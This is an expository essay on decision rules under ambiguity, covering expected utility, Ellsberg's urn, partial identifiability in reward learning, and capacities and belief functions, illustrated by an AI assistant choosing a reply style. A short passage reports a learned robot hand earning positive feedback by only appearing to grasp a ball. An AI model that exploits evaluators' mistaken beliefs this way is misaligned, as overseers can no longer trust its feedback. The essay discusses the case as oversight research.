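# Non-additive decision rules for acting under ambiguity about human preferences

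## Expected utility, ambiguity and an example

Expected utility, the standard rule in decision theory for choosing under uncertainty, requires a number for how good each possible result would be and probabilities for the different ways things might turn out. Non-additive decision rules are alternatives for cases where the evidence does not supply those probabilities. Some use degrees of belief that need not add up the way probabilities do, while others use a set of ordinary probability distributions instead of a single one. Economists have developed such rules since the 1980s, mostly to handle uncertainty about the world. Uncertainty about what a person wants can take the same form. An AI system acting on someone's behalf may have evidence that rules out many accounts of that person's preferences but leaves several, with nothing to show how probable each one is.

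### States, acts and expected utility

The usual framework comes from Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is one complete way the uncertain facts might be. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person choosing. An act assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three acts give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five wasted eggs.

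Utility is a number for how good a consequence is. The scale has a definite meaning: a consequence with utility 5 is exactly as good, to this person, as a fair coin toss between one with utility 10 and one with utility 0. (The zero point and the size of the unit are free, as they are for temperature.) The expected utility of an act *f* is then the average of its utilities over the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

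EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

The rule is to choose the act for which this number is highest.

Made-up utilities for the omelet show how much the probabilities matter. Suppose the bowl gives 10 if the egg is good and 0 if it is rotten, the saucer gives 9 and 7 (there is a saucer to wash), and throwing the egg away gives 7 and 8. If the egg is good with probability 0.9, the bowl has an expected utility of 9, the saucer 8.8 and throwing away 7.1, so the cook should use the bowl. At a probability of 0.8, the bowl drops to 8 and the saucer to 8.6, so the cook should use the saucer. The two are equal at 0.875. If the cook can say only that the egg is probably good, the rule can't give an answer.

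The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that a person's probabilities can be inferred from her bets, even when nobody has counted rotten eggs. Someone who would accept odds of 2 to 1 on an event, but no worse, believes in it to degree 1/3. Savage turned this idea into a theorem. He proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, she chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, with a single probability distribution and a utility function. Savage wanted the postulates mainly as a check on his own decisions, in the way that logic is a check on beliefs. A person who finds that her choices violate them can revise the choices.

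The most important postulate here is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it in *The sure-thing principle* (1988), a reprinted part of his book, with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy without waiting to learn who wins. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision outside logic was so readily accepted.

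For a table of acts and states, the principle is that if two acts have the same consequence in some state, the choice between them should not depend on what that consequence is. Whether it is a fortune or nothing, the person gets it in that state whichever act they choose.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn for which the principle seems much less convincing. Of its 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A person first chooses between betting on red or on black, then between betting on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow".

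| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Very often, Ellsberg reported, people prefer red to black and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

Suppose the person maximizes expected utility, with probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* for red, black and yellow. The only payoffs are $100 and $0, so we can set their utilities at 1 and 0, and the expected utility of each bet is its probability of winning. Preferring red to black then means *r* > *b*. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both inequalities. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much more she values $100 than $0, or on her believing that exactly a third of the balls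 are red.

The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, bets on red and on black both pay $0, while bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. If the ball is any other colour, "red or yellow" pays the same as red, and "black or yellow" pays the same as black. So anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

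Ellsberg's respondents tended to explain their choices by what they knew about the chances of winning. A bet on red wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, and adding yellow as a winning colour makes that chance uncertain, somewhere between 1/3 and 1. A bet on black wins with a chance of anything from 0 to 2/3, and adding yellow makes it exactly 2/3. People usually choose the bet with the known chance both times. Under the sure-thing principle, the yellow column is irrelevant because it is the same for both bets, but that column determines which bet has a known chance of winning. Many people still choose red over yellow after one red ball is removed from the urn, so the preference is more than a way of breaking ties.

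Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He had put such questions to many people, by his own account under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", to see whether thoughtful people would stand by their answers once they saw the conflict with the postulates. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu were among the economists who kept to the postulates, or said they would. Howard Raiffa was inclined towards the usual choices but felt guilty about it, and favoured more drill in the axioms as the remedy. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Savage himself wished to persist in violating them when Ellsberg last tested him.

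Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of the field, that later experiments found the same tendency in a simpler version with two urns, one known to be half black and half white and one of unknown composition. People prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. Their choosing this way does not make it rational, and a strict defender of expected utility has to say that they are making a mistake. But the pattern is stable, and some of the people who show it are experts in the theory.

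### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chooser has numerical probabilities, as with dice, from "unmeasurable" uncertainty. Savage's theorem seemed to make the distinction unnecessary, since anyone who satisfies its postulates acts as though she had numerical probabilities for everything. Ellsberg used his urn example to revive the distinction in a form that can be observed in choices.

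Ellsberg used the term ambiguity for uncertainty in which the evidence does not support a single probability distribution. This is well short of total ignorance. The person facing the urn knows that a third of the balls are red, so the possible distributions for red, black and yellow are (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), where λ can be anything from 0 to 2/3. She has no good reason to settle on one value of λ.

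In Ellsberg's own two-urn version, people who had seen a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn were still reluctant to bet on it, though somewhat less so. Ellsberg thought ambiguity depended on the amount of information, its reliability and how far it agreed, so even a lot of testimony can leave a situation highly ambiguous if it conflicts.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for acts with known probabilities over otherwise similar acts with unknown ones. It differs from risk aversion, which concerns only known probabilities. Someone who takes a sure $9 over a coin toss for $20 is risk averse, and expected utility can explain her choice by the curve of her utility function. If her utility for money is its square root, the $9 is worth 3 and the toss about 2.24. The curve can't explain ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's urn, because every bet pays $100 or $0 and the utility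 of amounts in between never enters the calculation. A person can like gambling at known odds and still dislike bets with unknown odds, or the other way round.

Not everyone is averse to ambiguity. A minority of Ellsberg's respondents chose the option with the unknown chance both times, which also violates the sure-thing principle. Hill mentions that if the balls can have ten colours instead of two, people tend to bet on the unknown urn.

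### The letter

Suppose an assistant must answer a letter for a user who can't be reached. Her records show that in one third of such cases she wants a brief reply. In the other two thirds she wants either a formal or a friendly reply, but nothing shows how those cases divide. Such gaps are common, since it is seldom clear from people's choices why they made them. This gives three preference hypotheses, each a possible account of what she wants, written as a utility function over outcomes. The assistant has four possible acts, since it can send a brief, formal or friendly reply, or a plain one, which is never ideal but always has some value.

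| Reply | Hypothesis 1: she wants brief | Hypothesis 2: she wants formal | Hypothesis 3: she wants friendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Friendly | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Plain | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The hypotheses replace Savage's states, and an act becomes a row of utilities. In the urn example, hypothesis 1 corresponds to drawing red, which has a known probability of 1/3, and hypotheses 2 and 3 correspond to drawing black and yellow.

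Averaging along a row assumes that a utility of 10 under one hypothesis is worth as much as a utility of 10 under another. We accept this for now, but it is a substantive assumption because the unit of each utility scale can be chosen freely.

The obvious thing to do is to divide the unexplained two thirds evenly, which gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/3. The expected utilities are then:

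- Brief: (10 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 3.33
- Formal: (0 + 10 + 2) / 3 = 4
- Friendly: (0 + 2 + 10) / 3 = 4
- Plain: (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3

Formal and friendly tie for the best, so by this calculation the assistant can send either. But the result depends heavily on the split between them. If she wants a formal reply in half of all cases and a friendly one in a sixth, which fits the records equally well, the expected utility of formal rises to 5.33 and that of friendly falls to 2.67, the lowest of the four. The values for brief and plain stay the same.

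Since the records contain no evidence on this point, the traditional justification for the even split is the principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Knight believed that a man who knew only that an urn held red and black balls would in practice have to bet as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg replied that many people, when asked what they would do, felt no such obligation.

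An older difficulty with the principle is that its verdict depends on how one lists the possibilities. Suppose the assistant divides hypothesis 3 into "friendly and chatty" and "friendly and warm", with the same utilities for both. Three hypotheses now share the two-thirds probability, at 2/9 each. The expected utility of friendly rises to 4.89 and that of formal falls to 3.11, below brief, although the assistant has learned nothing new about the user. Savage accepted that any workable decision problem has to be a "small world", cut down from everything that might matter, and he admitted that he could not formulate criteria for making the cut.

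Savage's postulates don't imply the even split either. They require only consistency, and an assistant that starts with a probability of one half for formal and one sixth for friendly can satisfy them as well as one that starts with one third for each option.

A more modest defence is that the even split is the assistant's best estimate. Ellsberg accepted that a person at the urn may think about who filled it and why, find that her reasons for expecting black and for expecting yellow balance out, and give them equal weights. But he argued that she can then ask how much to trust the estimate, and that the answer may reasonably affect what she does. That answer makes no difference to an expected utility calculation. If records over many years had shown a third of cases for each kind of reply, the probabilities would have been the same, and formal and friendly would still have scored 4.

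Defenders of single probabilities can point out that the two situations still differ in how much new evidence should change the assistant's belief, a point for which Hill cites the philosopher James M. Joyce. One letter in which the user insists on formality should greatly change the estimate of an assistant with no evidence about the split, but barely change that of an assistant with years of records. That seems right, but it concerns later letters. Expected utility gives both assistants the same advice about today's reply, and the dispute is over whether it should. Ellsberg has an exasperated follower of Savage argue that it should, because the bad possibilities already have their proper weight in the estimate, and giving them extra weight because the estimate is shaky counts them twice.

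## Why evidence about choices leaves preferences ambiguous

A few more letters might fill the gap in the letter-writer's records. But research on reward learning, the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements, has found gaps that would remain however much more evidence of the same kind was collected.

A reward function assigns a number to each step of an activity. The sum of these numbers over a whole course of events, or trajectory, is the trajectory's return. A reward function is therefore a preference hypothesis for tasks with many steps, with the return as the utility. The evidence about it, or feedback, consists mostly of demonstrations, in which the person does the task herself, and comparisons, in which she picks the better of two trajectories or two chatbot answers.

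### From feedback to a feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown reward function. Write *G*(ω; *r*) for the return of trajectory ω under a candidate function *r*. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, *J*(π; *r*) is its expected return, and *J*\*(*r*) is the highest expected return that any policy can reach. Three common kinds of feedback then leave these sets of candidates:

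- **Optimal expert.** The person follows policy π_E, and the learner assumes that she could not do better: { *r* : *J*(π_E; *r*) = *J*\*(*r*) }.
- **Hard preference.** She judges trajectory ω₂ to be at least as good as ω₁: { *r* : *G*(ω₁; *r*) ≤ *G*(ω₂; *r*) }.
- **Bradley-Terry comparison.** She picks ω₁ over ω₂ with probability *q*: { *r* : *q* = exp *G*(ω₁; *r*) / (exp *G*(ω₁; *r*) + exp *G*(ω₂; *r*)) }.

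The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people pick the better of two options more reliably when the difference in return is larger. The probability that they pick it, *q*, is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.73 when they differ by 1, and 0.95 when they differ by 3.

The true reward function must satisfy every constraint, so it lies in the intersection of these sets, called the feasible set. If the feasible set has more than one member, the reward function is only partially identifiable.

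Suppose a user's reward for a letter is the sum of *b* if it is brief, *f* if it is formal and *w* if it is warm, each between 0 and 1. She sees two brief letters, one formal and one warm, and picks the formal one. Treated as a hard preference, her choice means *b* + *w* ≤ *b* + *f*, so *w* ≤ *f*. If she picks the formal letter in 60% of such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives the sharper result *f* − *w* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Because *b* cancels in both cases, it could still be anywhere from 0 to 1 however many brief letters she compares. The assistant therefore couldn't tell whether she would rather have a brief letter or a long formal one.

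Lazzati and Metelli give a simulated example with a person, Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others. The learner receives six pieces of feedback, all consistent with her true rewards, and has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but the rewards consistent with the feedback, called the feasible set, allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The feedback is therefore compatible with her preferring either policy. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods use an arbitrary member of the feasible set as though it were the true reward. They propose guarding against the worst member instead.

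### What unlimited data would leave open

More feedback need not be enough to resolve the ambiguity, as the optimal-expert and hard-preference constraints show. A reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies every constraint of both kinds, because it makes every policy optimal and every pair of trajectories equally good. If some other function satisfies them, halving all its values produces another function that does too.

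Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what various kinds of feedback leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. One recurring ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state *s* and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor applied at each step. Over a complete trajectory the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state. The totals for all trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and someone watching demonstrations can't detect the change.

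They also show that a person who sometimes makes mistakes when comparing options can reveal more than one who never does, because under the Bradley-Terry model the frequency of her mistakes shows how far apart the options are in value. A perfectly consistent judge reveals only an order. If she always ranks A above B and B above C, returns of 3, 2 and 0 fit, and so do 3, 1 and 0. With the first set, she would prefer B for certain to a coin toss between A and C (2 against 1.5), while with the second she would prefer the coin toss (1.5 against 1). However, the error-prone judge's advantage depends on her errors having exactly the form the model assumes.

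Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If the same act is best under every member of the feasible set, the assistant doesn't need to know which member is true. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback are enough to compute a best policy in the environment where the learning took place. Purely ordinal comparisons are an exception, for the reason the coin toss illustrates.

New environments are much harder. A demonstration shows at most how good an action is on average over its possible results. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability and has an average reward of 5. Both results might be worth 5, or X might be worth 10 and Y nothing. If X has a probability of 0.9 in the new environment, the action is worth 5 on the first account and 9 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the results change, such data can leave the expected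 reward entirely open. (The proof needs rewards that depend on the result of an action, as they do here.)

Combining different sources of evidence can reduce the ambiguity if they leave different aspects of a person's preferences unresolved. Within one fixed environment, most sources leave similar aspects unresolved, so observing the person in several environments is more promising than observing her for longer in one.

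### Comparisons of answers to one prompt

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / (exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁))).

The last expression depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant *c*(*x*) to the reward of every answer to prompt *x* leaves it unchanged. The constant can be different for each prompt. If two answers to a medical question have rewards of 2 and 1, rewards of 102 and 101 fit the data equally well. The comparisons therefore show which answer people prefer, but not whether either answer is good.

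*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used training method, proves that the constant also doesn't change the best policy under the usual training objective. It doesn't change how acts rank by expected utility either. If every act gains 5 under one preference hypothesis, all their expected utilities rise by the same amount. But a rule that judges each act by the hypothesis under which it does worst compares utilities across hypotheses, so adding a constant under one hypothesis can change the result.

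Comparisons within prompts can also fail to show how large an improvement is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a choice between fixing a factual error in the answer to one prompt and improving the style of the answer to another. People may prefer the improved answer in both cases, but this doesn't show which improvement matters more to them. The paper proves that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can systematically find the model that people like most. To address this, Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgements based on what people would be willing to pay.

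The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of people's preferences from how often they make each choice, by assuming that their judgements are equally noisy whatever they are judging. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) drops this assumption and gives each answer both an average reward and a spread. Doubling all the averages and spreads then leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons can't identify either. Data on the probability that each answer's reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds can identify both.

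### Preferences and mistakes

So far, the learner has known how the person's preferences lead to her choices, and the person has chosen either perfectly or with random slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner *p* as a function that turns a person's reward function *R* into her policy π = *p*(*R*). The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. Even an observer who knows what she would do in every situation cannot recover *R* from π alone. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces π, namely the one that produces π regardless of the reward.

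The same behaviour could come from someone who wants nothing and acts on fixed habits, from someone who wants exactly what she does at each moment, or from someone who wants the opposite and fails every time. We can't tell these cases apart by watching her in more environments, though we could if we knew she acted optimally.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a couple of minus signs, so the pair (−*p*, −*R*) is about as simple as (*p*, *R*). The three odd explanations above are also among the simplest available. A realistic account would be longer because it would have to include facts such as how much stronger the social security effect is for chocolate than for wine.

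This last step is a conjecture that they support with informal arguments. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. But the result about minus signs needs only weak assumptions about the language, and it shows that simplicity alone is not enough to distinguish a preference from its reverse.

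Nobody seriously believes that users want the reverse of everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we rule this out using what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we don't get these assumptions from observing behaviour. People often agree about each other's motives because they share many of these assumptions.

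Suppose someone has only ever sent formal replies to a certain client. She may like formality with this client, or she may be reusing an old template she never got round to changing and would be glad of something friendlier. She would have sent the same letters in either case.

### What the evaluator believed

A person's beliefs cause a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results from economics showing that behaviour alone is not enough to determine her rewards, her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and how she weights the future all at once. When the reward is obvious, as for a tennis player who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, economists can infer the beliefs from behaviour. But an assistant trying to learn the reward needs to know the beliefs.

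With AI systems, the important beliefs are often about what the system did. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest attributing the feedback to what the evaluator thought had happened.

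In their model, the evaluator cares about certain features, and *R*(ω) is how much she values feature ω. Let λ(ω) be the extent to which a trajectory really has the feature, and ε(ω) the extent to which she believes it does. Then

true return = Σ λ(ω) · *R*(ω), while her feedback = Σ ε(ω) · *R*(ω).

If the learner knows the human's beliefs ε, each piece of her feedback gives an equation for *R*. *R* remains ambiguous if some change to it would leave all her feedback the same but alter the true return of some trajectory. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs are varied enough that adding and scaling them can produce the true features of every trajectory.

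In the robot hand example, the outcome can be described by two features, "grasped" and "only in front". If the evaluator believes in every video that the hand has grasped the ball, feedback of 10 shows that she values grasping at 10 but gives no information about how she values "only in front". Her feedback on a video from the side, where she can see the gap between hand and ball, would reveal that value. A learner who doesn't know her beliefs can't even infer that she values grasping at 10, because the same feedback could come from someone who saw exactly where the hand was and liked it there.

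Lang and Forré's work is theoretical and assumes that evaluators can report their feedback as exact numbers. They admit that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs precisely, and propose using large pretrained AI models to build a description broad enough to cover those beliefs.

### Incompleteness, disagreement and known variety

In all these cases, there is a fact about what the person wants, but the evidence neither settles it nor supports assigning probabilities to the possible answers. Other situations also produce several utility functions where we might expect only one, but they call for different treatment.

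The user may have no settled preference to discover. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that a single utility function assumes complete preferences, meaning that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. People who can't weigh their values against each other may not have complete preferences. One alternative the paper mentions is to give an option an interval instead of a single number.

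An interval from 2 to 10 for the friendly reply could represent either a user's incomplete preferences or an assistant's ignorance of a definite value, so the mathematics can be the same in both cases. If the assistant asks the user and she has a definite preference, a truthful answer removes the ambiguity, but if her preferences are incomplete, there may be nothing more to learn. Incompleteness also differs from indifference. An indifferent user would choose the formal reply if it were slightly improved, while a user with incomplete preferences might still be unable to choose.

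Now suppose three colleagues share the mailbox, and the assistant knows that one wants brief replies, another formal ones and the third friendly ones. The assistant has no uncertainty about what they want, but it still has to decide how much each colleague's wishes should count. That is a question about fairness, which more evidence about their preferences won't answer.

Or suppose a company has surveyed its users and found that a third want each kind of reply. The assistant is writing for a new user, whom the company has picked at random. The survey now supports the probabilities of 1/3, so the assistant faces risk, as in a bet on red in Ellsberg's urn. It would face ambiguity again if the user differed from those surveyed in some way that might matter.

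Feedback often doesn't show why people chose as they did. If 60% of pooled comparisons favour formal letters, everyone may have a slight, noisy preference for them, or 60% of people may always want them and 40% never. People who can't decide may also be clicking the top option. Asking the same people several times, with the options reordered, would help to separate these explanations.

### Can a prior settle it?

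A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities and updates them on the evidence, can accept all of this and see no need for a new decision rule. A feasible set is a set of hypotheses, and one can always put a prior probability distribution over it. Lazzati and Metelli describe their problem as "not Bayesian" because they know only that the true reward lies in the feasible set. The Bayesian can answer that they have chosen not to specify a prior. The Bayesian can add that the assistant has to send some reply, and if its choices satisfy Savage's postulates, it will act as though it had a distribution anyway, so it might as well choose one carefully.

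The prior doesn't have to be arbitrary either. General knowledge about people makes some hypotheses far more likely than others, so a Bayesian would dismiss the hypothesis that a user wants the reverse of everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann's own result supports the Bayesian case. They note that the probability of a person's behaviour, given her reward function, is undefined until one assigns probabilities to planners, so an observer who refuses to make any such assumptions can't learn from behaviour at all.

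This seems right as far as general knowledge goes. Beyond that point, the usual defence of priors is that enough evidence will correct a bad one, and here it won't. For two reward functions *r*₁ and *r*₂ that predict all the available feedback equally well, Bayes' rule gives

P(*r*₁ | data) / P(*r*₂ | data) = P(*r*₁) / P(*r*₂).

Whether an assistant starts out thinking *r*₁ three times as likely as *r*₂ or equally likely, a million letters will not change those odds. This also weakens Joyce's defence of single probabilities, because new feedback of this kind changes a shaky estimate of the odds between *r*₁ and *r*₂ no more than a firm one.

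Which prior counts as "even" still depends on how one describes the hypotheses. If every value of *b*, the user's reward for brevity, is equally likely between 0 and 1, the probability that *b* exceeds 0.5 is 1/2. If every value of *b*² is equally likely instead, that probability is 3/4. A prior can give more weight to simpler hypotheses, meaning those with shorter descriptions, but the lengths depend on the programming language used. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this amount can be arbitrarily large.

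A Bayesian can repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors. If one act is best under all of them, the choice of prior doesn't matter. In the letter example it matters, because the records are consistent both with priors that favour a formal reply and with priors that favour a friendly one.

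## Capacities: degrees of belief that need not add up

The letter-writer's records fit many priors, and any prior the assistant picks will contain information that the records lack. The assistant could instead keep numerical degrees of belief but drop the requirement that they add up.

An event is now a set of preference hypotheses. In the letter example, the event {2, 3} means that hypothesis 2 or hypothesis 3 is true, so the user wants either a formal or a friendly reply. A capacity ν assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every event and meets three conditions:

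- ν(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the event with no hypotheses in it.
- ν(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the set of all the hypotheses.
- If every hypothesis in *A* is also in *B*, then ν(*A*) ≤ ν(*B*).

A probability distribution meets these conditions and a fourth, additivity, which requires that *p*(*A* ∪ *B*) = *p*(*A*) + *p*(*B*) whenever *A* and *B* have no hypothesis in common. The mathematician Gustave Choquet studied capacities in the 1950s, and the economist David Schmeidler brought them into decision theory in the 1980s.

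Additivity requires the degrees of belief in an event and its complement to sum to 1, so little belief in one means a lot of belief in the other. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) object in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* that someone with limited information might reasonably have little confidence in either.

### The capacity of the letter example

In the records, the user wants a brief reply in one third of cases and either a formal or a friendly one in the rest. A natural capacity assigns each event the share of cases that certainly belong to it.

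| Event | What she wants | Capacity ν | Highest probability that fits the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1} | Brief | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {2} | Formal | 0 | 2/3 |
| {3} | Friendly | 0 | 2/3 |
| {1, 2} | Brief or formal | 1/3 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | Brief or friendly | 1/3 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | Formal or friendly | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | Any of them | 1 | 1 |

The capacity assigns 0 to "formal" and 0 to "friendly" but 2/3 to "formal or friendly". The gap of 2/3 is belief that the assistant has no evidence for dividing between the two. If each kind of reply had accounted for a third of cases in years of records, the capacity would be 1/3 for each hypothesis and 2/3 for each pair, and there would be no gap. A capacity can therefore distinguish an assistant that knows the split is even from one that knows nothing about the split.

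There are also cases in between. Suppose the assistant finds old letters showing that at least a sixth of all cases call for a formal reply and at least a sixth for a friendly one. Then ν({2}) and ν({3}) rise to 1/6, ν({1, 2}) and ν({1, 3}) rise to 1/2, and the gap shrinks to 1/3.

The assistant can give "formal" a capacity of 0 and still think she may want a formal reply. The last column of the table measures how far the records leave that possibility open. Its entry for *A* is 1 − ν(not *A*), so for "formal" it is 1 − ν({1, 3}) = 2/3. If the records ruled out formal replies, both the capacity and this entry would be 0.

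Capacities also avoid the even split's problem with relabelling. When the assistant divides "friendly" into "chatty" and "warm", "formal" still gets 0, "friendly" still gets 0 and the two together still get 2/3. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) treats it as a requirement of rational choice that a person's choice not depend on distinctions that make no difference to any available act. He takes the even split's failure to meet this requirement as a sign that no single prior can represent real ignorance.

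### Belief functions

We can describe the same capacity more briefly by dividing one unit of belief, or mass, among events, with each part placed on the smallest event that the evidence supports. In the letter example, 1/3 goes on {1} and 2/3 on {2, 3}. The value ν(*A*) is the sum of the masses on all events that lie wholly inside *A*. For example, {1, 2} contains {1} but not all of {2, 3}, so its value is 1/3. The sum of the masses on all events that overlap *A* gives the last column of the table.

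Capacities built from non-negative masses in this way are belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. An ordinary probability distribution is a belief function with all its mass on single hypotheses. At the other extreme, an agent that knows nothing puts all its mass on Ω.

In reward learning, a learner with no prior over the feasible set puts a mass of 1 on the whole set, so an event has a capacity of 1 if it includes every member of the set and 0 otherwise. In Lazzati and Metelli's road example, the learner would have a degree of belief of 0 that Alice prefers steering right and 0 that she prefers steering left.

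Any capacity can be converted into masses with a formula known as the Möbius transform:

*m*(*A*) = Σ (−1)^|*A* \ *B*| · ν(*B*), summed over all events *B* inside *A*,

where |*A* \ *B*| is the number of hypotheses in *A* but not in *B*. For {2, 3} this gives 2/3 − 0 − 0 = 2/3. For all three hypotheses together it gives 1 − (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) + (1/3 + 0 + 0) = 0, so no mass is left for Ω. As Miranda, Grabisch and Gil (2007), in *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities*, note, a capacity is a belief function exactly when none of its masses is negative.

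Sensible evidence can produce negative masses. Suppose the assistant knows only that none of the three kinds of reply is right more than half the time. Each single hypothesis gets a capacity of 0, since it might never be true, and each pair gets 1/2. The three pairs then have a mass of 1/2 each, for a total of 1.5. Masses must sum to 1, so the mass on Ω is −1/2. The capacity still makes sense as a set of bounds, but the masses no longer describe how much evidence supports each set of hypotheses.

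### From capacities to sets of probabilities

The core of a capacity is the set of probability distributions that give every event at least the value the capacity gives it. In the letter example, a distribution in the core must give at least 1/3 to {1} and at least 2/3 to {2, 3}. These add up to 1, so *p*({1}) is exactly 1/3 and the remaining 2/3 can be divided in any way between 2 and 3. The core is therefore the set of distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ between 0 and 2/3, as in Ellsberg's urn.

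One can also start from the probabilities. A credal set is the set of distributions that an agent treats as compatible with its evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has a complete set of probabilities. The lower probability of *A* is the lowest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. For the credal set (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), these lower and upper probabilities are the two columns of the table. In this example, the capacity and the credal set contain the same information.

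For this to work in general, the capacity needs some structure. A capacity is convex, or supermodular, if for all events *A* and *B*

ν(*A* ∪ *B*) + ν(*A* ∩ *B*) ≥ ν(*A*) + ν(*B*).

Convexity means that adding a hypothesis to a larger event raises the capacity by at least as much as adding it to a smaller event inside it. In the letter example, adding hypothesis 3 to {1} leaves the capacity unchanged, but adding it to {1, 2} raises the capacity by 2/3. All belief functions are convex. A convex capacity has a non-empty core, and its value for each event is the lowest probability that any distribution in the core gives to that event, as *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) sets out.

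A simple family of capacities shows what happens without convexity. Each capacity in the family assigns 0 to each of three hypotheses, the same number *x* to each pair, and 1 to all three together.

| Value of *x* | Kind of capacity |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/3 | Belief function |
| Above 1/3, up to 1/2 | Convex, but with a negative mass |
| Above 1/2, up to 2/3 | Not convex, with a non-empty core |
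| Above 2/3 | Empty core |

At *x* = 0.6, every distribution in the core gives each pair at least 0.6, and so gives each single hypothesis at most 0.4. Any two hypotheses then total at most 0.8, which leaves at least 0.2 for the third. The capacity gives each single hypothesis 0, which is less than the minimum implied by its values for the pairs. At *x* = 0.7, no distribution gives every pair the required probability. Each hypothesis belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' probabilities always add up to 2, but the capacity requires a total of at least 2.1.

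The capacity with *x* = 0.7 meets all three conditions and never gives a combined event less weight than its separate parts have in total. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) warns that even capacities that look cautious can have an empty core. An assistant with such a capacity would have beliefs that no division of cases could make true, so its designer should check for an empty core when the numbers are guesses.

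### What a capacity can leave out

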